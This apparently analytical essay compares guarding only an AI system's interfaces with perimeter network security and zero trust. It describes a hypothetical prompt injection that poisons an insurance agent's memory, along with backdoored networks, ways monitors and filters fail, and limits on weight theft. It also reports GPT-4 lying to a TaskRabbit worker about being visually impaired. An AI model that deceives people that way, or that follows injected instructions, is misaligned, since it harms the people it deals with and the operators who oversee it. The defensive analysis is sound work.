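# Guarding only the interfaces of an AI system: the case for it and the case against it

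## Perimeters in network security and the inside of an AI system

An AI system built around a language model takes in text and produces text or actions, such as replies, search queries, payments and commands to other programs. Its operator can protect it by checking what goes in and what comes out. For example, filters can block dangerous questions and answers, and a fixed rule can cap the size of a payment. An interface is any point where data or actions cross the system's boundary, and a boundary check is a filter, rule or limit at an interface. Internal activity is what happens between the interfaces, including the model's computation, the reasoning text it writes, and the memory, messages and files that the system's components share. Internal monitoring means observing that activity while the system runs, to detect or stop harm.

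An AI system can have boundary checks and no internal monitoring. Critics compare this arrangement to perimeter defence, the practice of protecting a computer network at its outer edge and trusting whatever is inside. Network security no longer relies on that practice. Defenders of the arrangement value checks that are simple and independent of the model.

### The firewall years

*The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023), a history based on archives and interviews, describes how companies moved from shared mainframes to networks of separate machines during the 1980s, with some running tens of thousands of machines by the end of the decade. Connecting such a network to the internet could expose every machine on it to strangers. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, slowed the entire internet. The firewall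 became the popular remedy. It sits between an organisation's network and the outside, and lets through only the kinds of traffic the organisation permits. In *A Network Firewall*, Ranum (1992) called it unacceptable to connect a private corporate network without one, and mentioned hospitals and insurance companies among the organisations with confidential records to protect.

The lasting image of this arrangement comes from *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990), which describes the machines that linked the telephone company AT&T to the internet. Cheswick wrote that the old gateway's protection had left the internal machines untested, "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". A sweep of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs, around the time of the worm, found more than 300 with at least one known security hole. People installed an operating system and forgot about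 it, and passwords were weak or missing.

The gateway kept the worm out, though partly by luck. AT&T had a second, unguarded link to the outside, and the few machines at the far end that had a record of it went down before the worm could cross.

Cheswick's replacement used two machines. The outer one faced the internet and held nothing secret, because he assumed that intruders might take it over. It could reach the inner one only through a private link, which offered three services: mail delivery to approved machines, logins after a challenge-and-response test, and logging. He acknowledged that attackers who took over both machines could get at everything behind them, and that employees could always carry in an infected program themselves. His best defence against infected programs was to keep scanning the internal machines for holes.

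The paper that the image comes from is more careful than the image suggests, and Spencer and Pizio write that advocates of the perimeter were in general less naive than later critics claimed. They cite the memo from a 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design. The memo recorded the worry that firewalls give "a false sense of security" and make people careless behind them. According to the same memo, everyone had a firewall anyway because configuring a large number of machines for good security was a hard administrative problem.

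### From de-perimeterisation to zero trust

The organised criticism of perimeter security came from customers. Security chiefs at large companies, including Royal Mail, BP and the chemicals firm ICI, began meeting in 2003 and formally launched the Jericho Forum in January 2004, naming it after the biblical city whose walls fell down. They called the change they wanted de-perimeterisation, a word from a 2001 paper by Jon Measham of Royal Mail. They argued that the perimeter was already dissolving because partner companies needed access to internal systems, staff worked from other firms' premises, and more and more of the traffic crossing the firewall was encrypted. Paul Simmonds, one of the founders, told Spencer and Pizio that AstraZeneca in the 1990s had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 firewall rules that nobody had documented. He called a perimeter in that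 condition a sieve, because it keeps out amateur attackers and little else.

In its "Commandments" of May 2007, the Jericho Forum accepted that boundary firewalls might continue to provide basic protection, but it wanted individual systems and data to be able to protect themselves, because an asset is generally easier to protect the closer the protection is to it. In October 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013) declared the Forum's mission accomplished and called de-perimeterisation an established "fact". They were writing for The Open Group, the industry consortium that managed the Forum, so their verdict was not independent. Firms took much longer to rebuild their networks than to accept the term.

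Besides porous borders, another complaint about perimeters was that they don't guard against people already inside. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), a report for the research firm Forrester, centres on this complaint and argues against the old image. Its main case is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to customers of the three big American credit bureaus, and so had access to those customers' passwords and subscription codes. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He set up a laptop that downloaded the reports automatically. He left the job in 2000, but the downloads continued until 2002. The US government estimated that the ring stole about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million. Neither his old employer nor the bureaus noticed. Ford Motor Credit, a client of the bureaus, uncovered the scheme by reading its bills.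 A firewall lets through a request with a valid password like any other, so it would not have stopped the downloads.

<br>

Kindervag's answer was zero trust: no user, device or component earns trust from where it sits, so the organisation checks each request. He asked for secure access to every resource regardless of location, for the least privilege that lets a person do the job, and for the inspection and logging of all traffic, internal traffic included. The last demand is easy to overlook. Kindervag wanted more checkpoints, and he also wanted a record of what went on between them. (The phrase is older than his use of it. Stephen Marsh had it in a doctoral thesis of 1994, about trust as something one can describe mathematically.)

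Google supplied the large working example of security that doesn't rely on a perimeter. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about the company's design, traces it to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated intrusion in 2009 after which Google began to rethink how employees and devices reach internal applications. Ward and Beyer (2014) describe the design from inside Google in *BeyondCorp* and do not mention the attack. They compare perimeter security to a castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge can move freely inside, and argue that with phones, laptops and cloud services, much of what matters is now outside the walls.

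Their remedy puts the company's applications on the public internet, behind a proxy that examines every request. When someone opens the code-review tool, the proxy grants access only if that person belongs to the engineering group, the laptop is on the company's inventory and in good standing, and both have a sufficient trust level. Connecting from a Google office gives no more access than connecting from a coffee shop. The migration was gradual, and in 2014 Ward and Beyer still expected a long tail of applications that would be hard to migrate.

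By 2020 the idea had become official guidance in the United States. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives three reasons for abandoning the perimeter. An enterprise with remote staff and cloud services has no single, easily identified perimeter. Perimeter firewalls are less useful against attacks that start inside. Once attackers are through, nothing hinders lateral movement, the spread from one compromised component to others within the boundary. Rose and colleagues compare the old model to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then wait near the gates, all trusted to the level of that check. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. Zero trust shrinks the zone by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever it protects.

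Rose and colleagues add some qualifications that popular accounts of zero trust tend to omit. Most definitions of zero trust still refer to perimeters of some kind, only smaller ones. Most organisations will combine zero trust with older, perimeter-based security. The principles apply to work within an organisation or with its partners, but not to anonymous dealings with the public, since a company cannot impose its internal policies on its customers. Zero trust therefore keeps firewalls but drops the assumption that anything behind one is safe.

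### Four levels of an AI system

The inside of a company network contains machines, accounts and cables. What counts as the inside of an AI system depends on where one draws the boundary. It helps to separate four levels, each contained in the next: the model, the agent, the group of agents, and the computing cluster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) instead divides such systems into eight layers along the path that information takes, from source data through retrieval, model, memory and reasoning to tools, action and feedback. Dividing by containment is more useful for a question about boundaries, because each level then has its own boundary.

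The model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into short pieces, turns them into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At this level, the interfaces are the prompt (everything the model receives) and the text it returns, while the activations are internal. The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action, also counts as internal because the surrounding software usually treats it as intermediate work and does not act on it. However, the network produces it in the same way as the answer, and anyone who has it can read it.

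An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps. Ordinary software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to send to it. The software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next call. This repeats until the task is done. Besides the user's message and the reply, an agent's interfaces include calls to outside services and the data those services return. Its notes, plans and memory are internal activity, as is everything inside the model.

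Tools also expose a model to prompt injection, a danger that rarely arises when a model without tools talks with one user. The model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows text in that data as if it were an instruction. The text can come from a web page or email whose author has no account on the system.

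Agents in a group pass tasks and results to one another, and may share files or a common memory. The group's interfaces are the places where any member deals with users or outside services, and traffic among members is internal to the group. But a message from one agent to another also crosses the interfaces of those two agents. Checking that message therefore guards an interface of the individual agent, but is internal monitoring for the group.

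The computing cluster is the set of machines on which all of this runs, with its storage, internal network and credentials. Its interfaces are its connections to the internet, its operators' logins and the channels through which new software arrives. Traffic between servers, running processes and stored files are internal. Engineers often run an agent within the cluster in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to contain a program's effects, which creates a smaller boundary inside the large one. The terms of network security apply almost literally to a cluster, since it is a computer network and can suffer lateral movement. Applying them to the model, with its layers of numbers, is an analogy that needs justification.

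### An insurer's claims assistant

An imaginary insurer uses an agent to settle small household claims. A customer writes that a burst pipe has ruined a kitchen floor, and encloses a plumber's invoice. The agent reads the letter, searches a document store for the policy and earlier claims, and checks its memory for notes on past dealings with the customer. It sends the invoice to a second agent, which compares the prices with a list and returns a figure. The first agent then calls a payment tool and writes to the customer. Both agents run on part of a cluster that the insurer rents.

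An insurer that guards only the interfaces has several obvious places to do it:

| Place of the check | What the check can examine | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming letters and enclosures | The customer's text and files | What the model makes of them, and any note it stores |
| Call to the payment tool | Payee, amount, claim number | The reasoning and the second agent's message behind the amount |
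| Outgoing reply | The wording of the letter | Whether the reasons in the letter are the ones that produced the decision |
| The cluster's internet connection | Destination and volume of traffic, and content where it is not encrypted | Traffic between the two agents and the document store |

Now suppose the January invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any software that reads it to record that this customer's invoices need no verification. This is a prompt injection, and the assistant follows it by adding a note to its memory. The January claim is honest and the insurer pays it. In March the same customer sends a short, unremarkable letter with an inflated invoice. The assistant finds the note, tells the second agent to skip the comparison, and pays £1,900.

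Everything is in order at the payment tool, since the payee is the policyholder, the claim is open, and the amount is below the tool's £2,000 limit. The March letter contains nothing odd either. A filter on incoming documents could have caught the hidden line only in January, when no money depended on it. A sentence in the assistant's memory and a message between two agents link the events of the two months, and both are internal activity at the level of the group. Someone reading the memory or the message log could have found them, if the insurer kept a log and the reader knew what to look for.

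An insurer that leaves those places unobserved accepts the black-box trade-off. (Engineers call a device a black box when they deal with it only through its inputs and outputs.) The insurer gives up sight of internal activity, including the note in the memory, the message to the second agent, and the computation that produced them both. In exchange, its protection is simpler, because a rule about payees and amounts fits on a page, and cheaper, because nobody has to record or interpret activations, reasoning text or messages between agents. The protection is also independent of the model. The £2,000 limit holds whichever model runs behind it, so the insurer can buy the model from an outside company and replace it next year without changing the rule.

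## The argument that interface-only protection repeats an abandoned defence

The insurer in the example lost £1,900 although none of its checks malfunctioned. Critics of such arrangements say that network security has already been through this. No single text is known to state their argument in full. Security researchers, auditors and columnists each hold parts of it, and some who supply a premise would not accept the conclusion. Put together, it runs like this:

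1. Protection that checks only the interfaces of an AI system leaves its internal activity unobserved.
2. Perimeter defence had the same structure, with checks at the edge and little scrutiny behind it.
3. Network perimeters failed for reasons that one can identify.
4. Those reasons hold for AI systems too.
5. So guarding only the interfaces of an AI system is inadequate on its own.

The conclusion is modest. It allows that boundary checks are useful, and it makes no promise that watching the inside would work.

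The argument also depends less on the comparison with networks than it seems to. If a reason the old defence failed also holds for AI systems, it counts against interface-only protection whether or not an AI system resembles a company network. The history mainly supplies a list of failures to look for, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that the old reasons still apply.

### An opaque inside

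Interface-only protection leaves the inside of the system unobserved almost by definition, but it is still attractive. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes engineers under time pressure who cannot make a general-purpose model perfectly safe. They deploy it anyway and add guardrails to catch the bad outputs.

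In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, discuss neural networks and similar trained systems, which they call "connectionist". A skilled programmer can read a conventional program and understand how it works, but a neural network spreads its decisions over so many numbers that nobody can translate them into terms a person would follow. Attacks on it therefore show, in essence, only in its wrong behaviour, which may itself be hard to notice.

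Their example is a network that recognises traffic signs. An attacker slips pictures into its training data that show stop signs with a yellow sticky note, labelled as 100 speed limit signs. The trained network reads ordinary stop signs correctly and does well in its tests, but it misreads a stop sign that carries the note. Testers are unlikely to discover this by chance, because there are far too many possible inputs to search. Even LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, has 2<sup>6272</sup> possible inputs.

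Most of the advice from Berghoff and colleagues counts in favour of interface-only protection. They complained that almost all the research of the time looked for defences inside the AI system. They called those defences a last line of defence and wanted other measures to reinforce it, such as a guard who watches several border-control machines at once, additional sensors, or several differently trained models that vote. However, they also wanted better methods for explaining what a network does. Their paper supports the premise about opacity but leaves open whether anyone should monitor the inside of a running model.

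Since 2020, part of the inside has become readable because many language models now write out their reasoning. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets a minimal standard for the attacks a model should resist, recommends that providers monitor reasoning traces, hidden scratchpads and plans for using tools. These may show that a model is complying with a harmful request before the reply does, especially if the reply is in code or another language. The hidden text also doesn't have to follow a user's style instructions, so it could be easier to keep in a form that a monitor can check. The recommendation is based on developers' published defences and lessons from attacking models, but the paper includes no experiment measuring what monitoring adds to the other layers of defence.

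*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable systems. Its methods for detecting misuse go beyond examining text and include classifiers that draw on a model's activations.

Other critics use "inside" to mean the workflow around the model, not the model's internals. SC Media's *AI agents have broken the security perimeter* describes a support agent that reads a customer's ticket, searches internal documents, pulls data from the customer database and issues a refund. The commentary argues that security tools concentrate on the initial request, while the risk lies in the steps that follow. It rejects the idea that agent security is a problem with models, because a model can behave exactly as expected while the workflow around it fails. An operator could address this criticism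 with message logs and permission checks alone, without reading the model's activations.

So critics who agree that "the inside" goes unwatched may be asking for quite different things.

### From network failures to AI failures

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, come closest to making the whole argument. Their survey covers systems in which several language models cooperate on or near devices such as cars and hospital equipment. They call the existing defences perimeter-based because each builds or extends a zone whose contents are trusted. They recommend zero trust, including continuous monitoring of what the models send one another.

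Their list of perimeter defences is very broad. It includes output filters and firewalls, but also adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs until it resists them. This changes the numbers inside the model, so it is odd to call it a perimeter defence. A criticism that covers so many earlier defences isn't very informative about filters in particular.

Liu and colleagues give three reasons why such defences struggle. One, they argue, is that capabilities keep exceeding what designers expect, which makes a clear boundary hard to draw. Their example is a safety test in which GPT-4 faced a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. It got past the puzzle by recruiting a human worker through the website TaskRabbit and telling the worker that it was visually impaired. But that message left the system through an interface. The designers had failed to foresee a use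 of that interface, which is a different problem from not knowing where the boundary is.

Critics also object that output filters act only after harmful content exists, so the content can leak before the filter removes it. This is a fair objection to a filter that acts on text already on its way to a reader, but it doesn't apply to a payment limit, which takes effect before any money moves.

Their best reason is lateral movement. They cite work in which a malicious prompt planted in one model spreads to others through the ordinary messages the models exchange. The network vocabulary fits well here. Filters at the outer edge would check the original text once but not the messages that passed it on.

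David Schwed, an executive at the AI infrastructure company SVRN, makes a different argument against perimeter defence in CyberScoop's *AI security's 'Great Wall' problem*. He disputes the belief that hardening the cloud servers makes an AI system secure. He writes that a fortress can work if the boundary is clean and the workload is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same result, but that AI systems meet neither condition. They depend on outside code, data pipelines and plug-ins, and on people who can change any of these. Schwed's remedy includes a trace from input to outcome, showing what context went in, which tools the agent called and which policy was in force. Like the record that the SC Media commentary calls for, this trace would cover the agent's work but not the computation inside the model.

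The old complaint about insiders applies most directly. Kindervag's main example was a help-desk worker whose laptop downloaded credit reports with valid passwords. Darapaneni and colleagues invent a similar case, in which a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent compares quotes and may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. It reads a vendor's catalogue page, follows an instruction on it, and places forty bad orders. The agent has a valid identity and a role that permits ordering, and it works during business hours. The help-desk worker intended to steal, but in this case nobody inside the company intends anything improper, so a search for suspicious people would find none.

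The security chief of the network-security firm Cato Networks makes the same point in TechRadar's *Why 'never trust, always verify'*, arguing that confirming an agent's identity at login doesn't show whether its next action is safe. In *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, Abrams (2026) adds the example of an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email. An attacker who gets it to do one after the other can leak the records without violating either permission. Abrams writes for Akamai, which sells the segmentation software he recommends, but anyone can check the example by reasoning through the permissions.

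Shah and colleagues base a design on the comparison with insiders. It is meant to guard against a misaligned model, meaning one that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Training is the first defence. In case it fails, they would treat the model as an untrusted insider, restrict what it can access, and monitor it.

Vincent, chief technology officer of the platform Outerlimit, thinks in *The key to agentic security* that reasoning about agents as if they were staff breaks down quickly. When firms judge risk, they rely on employees caring about their careers, colleagues and reputations, and they cannot rely on those motives in an agent. This is a good objection to trusting an agent as far as one trusts an employee. It is a much weaker objection to the proposal from Google DeepMind, which starts from distrust, because if those motives are missing, that is a reason for tighter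 controls.

### What auditors miss, and whether a guard misses it too

The most developed case against working blind comes from auditing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish auditors by what a developer lets them use. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's parameters and activations and train it further. (Grey-box access lies between the two, and the paper has a separate category for documents, training data and other information about how a system came about.)

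They give five reasons why black-box access limits an audit. Not all of them apply to a boundary check, because it works on live traffic, while an audit takes place in a test environment.

| Limit on an auditor who can only send queries | Does it limit a check on a running system? |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are too many to try, so rare failures such as backdoors escape | In part. The check examines every input that arrives, but its designers tested it on a sample |
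| The auditor cannot study components separately, for example the model without its filters | Yes for a model that the operator rents and cannot open, no for messages between its own agents |
| The choice of queries biases the result, and a developer who knows them can adjust the model to pass | In another form. Nobody selects the live inputs, but attackers who know the filter can write around it |
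| Explanations based on inputs and outputs are often unreliable, and a model's account of its decision tends not to match its actual reasoning | Yes, wherever a reviewer relies on the reasons given |
| Finding a failure offers little help in repairing it | Only after an incident. A rule can stop a payment without a diagnosis |

The difference in the first row matters most. An auditor has to predict how a system will behave on untried inputs, and Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee a correct prediction without further assumptions. A guard has the narrower task, though it can still be hard, of deciding whether one particular letter or payment is acceptable.

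Much of what white-box access adds is also useful only in testing, not while the model is answering customers. Auditors can use gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output, to build attacks far more efficiently than by trial and error. They can also train a model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability resurfaces.

Reading a model's internal representations is an auditing method that could also help guard a deployed system. Suppose an auditor is worried about sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples of the model pandering or not pandering. If a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two differently. Such a classifier could in principle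 also run on live traffic, as a probe. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and say that analysing large models thoroughly is an open challenge.

They also remark that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that its users can only access as a black box. An operator could accept everything in their paper, commission a thorough white-box audit before launch, and then run the model with checks only at its interfaces. Their evidence strongly supports examining a model's internals during testing, but is only suggestive about monitoring them in service.

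### Where the comparison with networks gives way

Operators who relied on perimeter defence trusted the inside of a network and left it largely unobserved. Critics tend to treat these as the same thing, though an operator can do one without the other. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a family of defences that treat the model as untrusted, leave its inside unexamined, and put the protection into the surrounding software. One example, FIDES, labels all the data an agent handles for secrecy and trustworthiness, and enforces fixed rules about where labelled data may go, without requiring anyone to know what the model is computing.

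This has a precedent in the firewall years. Cheswick designed his gateway on the assumption that intruders might take over its outer machine.

The charge of repeating an old mistake therefore applies to an operator who filters the chat window but gives the agent passwords that give it broad access. It largely does not apply to an operator who assumes the model might output anything and limits what any output can do. The insurer did some of both, since it distrusted its assistant with amounts above £2,000 but trusted it completely with smaller ones.

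Another difficulty is that zero trust requires something to verify. On a company network, that means users with roles, laptops on an inventory, and rules about who may read which database. Engineers can create equivalents for agents. Darapaneni and colleagues propose giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, with credentials that expire within minutes, and a token naming the person it acts for, the tools it may use and the sum it may spend.

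A neural network has no such parts, because its layers don't request access to one another. Each layer passes its numbers to the next whether the task is a recipe or a poison, and the numbers carry no label that a rule could use. Berghoff and colleagues suggest building AI systems from small modules that people can check one by one, which would give the inside something like segments. But they offer this as a hope for moderately small models, and today's language models are much larger. "Zero trust" literally describes a group of agents or a computing cluster, but it is a metaphor when applied to the layers of a single model.

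Zero trust works mainly through gates, not by looking inside things, and it has more gates than a perimeter does. Google's proxy approved or refused requests without anyone having to know why an engineer wanted to open the code-review tool. Proposals for AI follow the same pattern. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors and secret loyalties in models, applies zero trust by treating a model's outputs as untrusted, validating its behaviour, limiting its autonomy and isolating it. Abrams wants to remove every network path that an agent has no business need for.

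Darapaneni and colleagues put a gate in front of every tool. The gate's policy takes into account the value of an action, whether it is reversible, where data would go, and above all where the instruction came from. It does not try to recognise prompt injections. If the instruction came from text that the agent retrieved, the policy forbids irreversible actions outright, which would have stopped the first of the forty orders. The drawback is that orders, payments and deletions must wait for a person to review them, even when the rightful user asks for them.

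The book concedes that these gates have limits. The software that runs the agent has to label the source of each instruction correctly, and the attack that compromised the agent might corrupt the labels too. The policy also evaluates each action separately, so a series of permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. For that reason, the design keeps a record of every decision, including the sources the agent retrieved and the memory entries it read. This record is the counterpart of the internal traffic log that Kindervag wanted alongside more checkpoints. It is internal monitoring at the level of the agent, but it requires no access to activations.

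Critics of fixed boundaries often propose better boundaries. *ATrust* (2026) objects that existing defences generally set a fixed boundary around the information an agent may trust, which can exclude evidence that the task requires. It proposes expanding the boundary step by step as the task proceeds. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that filters at an agent's boundary are fundamentally limited when the agent can reason about oversight and adapt to it. It concludes that permission decisions must be made outside the agent, in software that the operator trusts. It also observes that zero trust architecture, as NIST set it out in 2020, provides no threat model for AI agents. Critics who invoke zero trust are therefore extending it to a case that NIST did not work out.

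The comparison fails in another way, though it is harder to say which side gains from this one. A company network mostly contains things an intruder wants, such as records and passwords, while an AI system also contains whatever decides what to do next. This favours the critics, because an attacker who can influence that decision doesn't have to steal anything. The system itself will make a payment, for example, through the proper channel and within the rules.

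On the other hand, a bad decision inside a model harms no one outside until it becomes a reply, a tool call or a message. If an operator controls every such output, a rule applied to outputs covers all of the model's decisions, including those that nobody understands, which favours guarding the interfaces. The comparison with a human insider is also imperfect, because a model's operator can record every activation, while no employer can record an employee's thoughts. The operator may not be able to interpret the recording, however.

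The premises that the inside of an AI system is opaque and that network perimeters failed are secure. Interface-only protection resembles a network perimeter only where an operator trusts what it does not watch. Whether perimeters' reasons for failure also apply to AI systems is a question of fact, and probably has more than one answer. The insider problem applies wherever a harmful request looks like a legitimate one, so its seriousness depends on how often a check can tell them apart. The objection that borders are porous depends on whether operators can list and control all the exits. The worry about lateral movement depends on what compromised agents have done outside the laboratory.

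Even if every premise holds, showing that interface protection is inadequate on its own does not by itself show that operators should monitor the model. An operator could respond with more gates, with logs of what its agents do, or with probes on activations, and most of the critics here ask for gates and logs. Vincent grants that research into what models compute is important and can help reduce harmful outputs, but he denies that it provides real security. He argues that nobody can list every dangerous concept in advance and that security providers have no access to the internal weights of most models in use.

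## The case for guarding the boundary

People who defend boundary checks can concede that nobody understands what a large model computes. They take this as a reason to put the protection in a part of the system simple enough to understand. They argue that a few well-placed rules can completely prevent certain harms, even if the model is malicious or an attacker controls it. The idea predates the firewall and began as a defence against insiders.

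### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) found that defences against outsiders were largely adequate. The unsolved problem was the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and writes programs to get at other people's data. Operating systems were supposed to keep users apart, but they ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code had unrestricted access to memory. A mistake anywhere in it could expose other users' data, and checking it all was practically impossible. Fixing the known mistakes was not enough, since attackers had broken into systems whose owners claimed to have fixed them.

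Anderson proposed to leave most of the operating system unverified. A small mechanism would stand between running programs and everything they might want to use, such as files, devices and other programs. Whenever a program asked for something, the mechanism would compare the request with a list of what that program's user was authorised to do, and it would treat permission to read separately from permission to change. Anderson called this a reference monitor. The mechanism that puts it into practice has to meet three requirements:

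1. Every access passes through it, including those by the operating system itself.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure that it is correct.

The insurer's £2,000 payment limit can meet all three requirements. It meets the first if only the payment tool holds the bank credentials, so the assistant can't move money any other way. It meets the second if the tool runs on a separate machine that the assistant cannot log in to, and accepts only a payee, an amount and a claim number from the assistant. It meets the third because comparing a number with 2,000 takes only a few lines of code. Some boundary checks can never meet all three. For example, a filter that uses a second language model to judge whether a letter looks suspicious is itself a large neural network, which nobody can verify in Anderson's sense.

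A probe on a model's activations meets these requirements less well. The operator can run it on everything the model processes, which satisfies the first. But attackers who cannot change the probe's code can still choose the text that produces the activations it reads. Even if the probe is tiny, its accuracy depends on what those activations mean, and so on the whole network. Nobody can yet prove that a particular pattern appears whenever a large model is about to cause harm.

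A compromised assistant chooses the amount that the payment rule checks, but it gains nothing by misreporting it, because the bank pays that same amount. A probe, by contrast, detects a sign that usually accompanies harm, and either can occur without the other. Better methods for interpreting networks might make such signs more reliable. Until then, a probe can be a useful detector, but it can't give the kind of assurance that Anderson wanted.

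### Guarantees that hold whatever happens inside

The payment rule makes it possible to prove that no single payment will exceed £2,000, whatever the assistant computes. The proof requires knowing how the payment tool works and that no payment can bypass it, but requires no knowledge of the assistant. No finite number of tests on the assistant could prove the same limit.

The guarantee covers only what the rule covers. Forty payments of £1,900 would all pass, so the insurer would need a second rule capping the daily total to limit the damage. It could set that cap at an amount it can afford to lose, and would then survive fraud even if it failed to recognise it.

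A limit on volume can protect the model itself in the same way. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's controls. A large model's weights might take up a terabyte (10<sup>12</sup> bytes). If the owner limits outgoing data to *r* bytes per second, a thief needs at least *S*/*r* seconds to send *S* bytes, regardless of how they broke in.

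| What the thief has to send | At 1 MB/s | At 10 kB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of weights | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 gigabytes of weights | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1 kilobyte of passwords | a thousandth of a second | a tenth of a second |

These times assume that the thief gets the entire upload allowance and legitimate traffic uses none of it. The second row could describe a smaller model, or a large one that the thief has compressed to a tenth of its size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies this kind of compression and still rates strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. An owner who relies on an upload limit has to calculate the time a theft would take from the compressed size.

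The cap also has to leave room for the model's answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, count about 17 bits for each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. At that rate, 10 kB/s carries about 4,700 tokens per second, enough for roughly a hundred simultaneous replies at 50 tokens per second each. That may suit a research group but is far too little for a popular public chatbot. Owners can also compress the answers, which lets them set a lower cap. Ordinary compression shrinks text to about a third of its size, and Rinberg and colleagues reached about 3 per cent by having a model rewrite each answer more briefly before encoding it.

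Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, which describes its safeguards for more capable models, presents the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, because unusual use of bandwidth can reveal a theft in progress and security systems can then block it. Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. This claim is weaker than the guarantee above because it relies on someone noticing, and the limits were not yet that low when Anthropic wrote it. Setting up the controls also had the unexpected benefit of forcing Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

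A simple count of messages can support the cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes requiring every message that leaves a model's server to match an incoming request. A program hidden on the server then cannot send data unprompted, so the thief needs an outside accomplice who keeps sending requests.

### The SL5 draft

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of security for AI developers. The fifth should plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of a standard for that level, and it assumes an opponent equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes people from AI companies, data centres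 and government. Nobody operates at this level yet. Current best practices at AI companies fall short of it, according to the project's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The draft puts model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The network contains weight enclaves, isolated zones for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. AI models write and run their own research experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues set the limit so low that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long even if nobody detected the attempt.

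A bandwidth limit at the boundary protects the weights only if they are much larger than the outputs that have to cross it. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it fails. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, so training one model across several sites may be infeasible, and they list this as an open question. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing a model's reasoning text from its answers before the answers leave the enclave. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would then have to do so inside the enclave.

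Thiergart and colleagues want the cap combined with monitoring of the traffic, including for hidden messages, and closer supervision of staff with more sensitive access. The cap limits the loss if all of those measures fail, which is what the boundary does best. This position is more defensible than relying on the boundary alone.

### Checking a chip without trusting it

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) applies similar reasoning to accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Its proposed design, flexHEG, is meant to let developers prove claims about how they use their chips without revealing trade secrets. For example, a country might want proof that a rival is keeping to a treaty limit on the size of training runs.

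Its main parts are a "guarantee processor", which checks that use of the chip follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure around the hardware. In the version described as more robust, an interlock sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The guarantee processor can then monitor or control that flow while treating the accelerator as a black box. It can also encrypt whatever leaves and give the keys only to approved chips, so that data sent anywhere else is unreadable.

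The design comes close to Anderson's three requirements, though Petrie and Aarne do not present it that way. Everything has to pass through the interlock. The enclosure protects against tampering, either by leaving visible traces of an attempt or by permanently disabling the chip. The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, with a published design that outsiders can audit. For extra assurance, three processors from different manufacturers could run the same check, and the majority result would be used.

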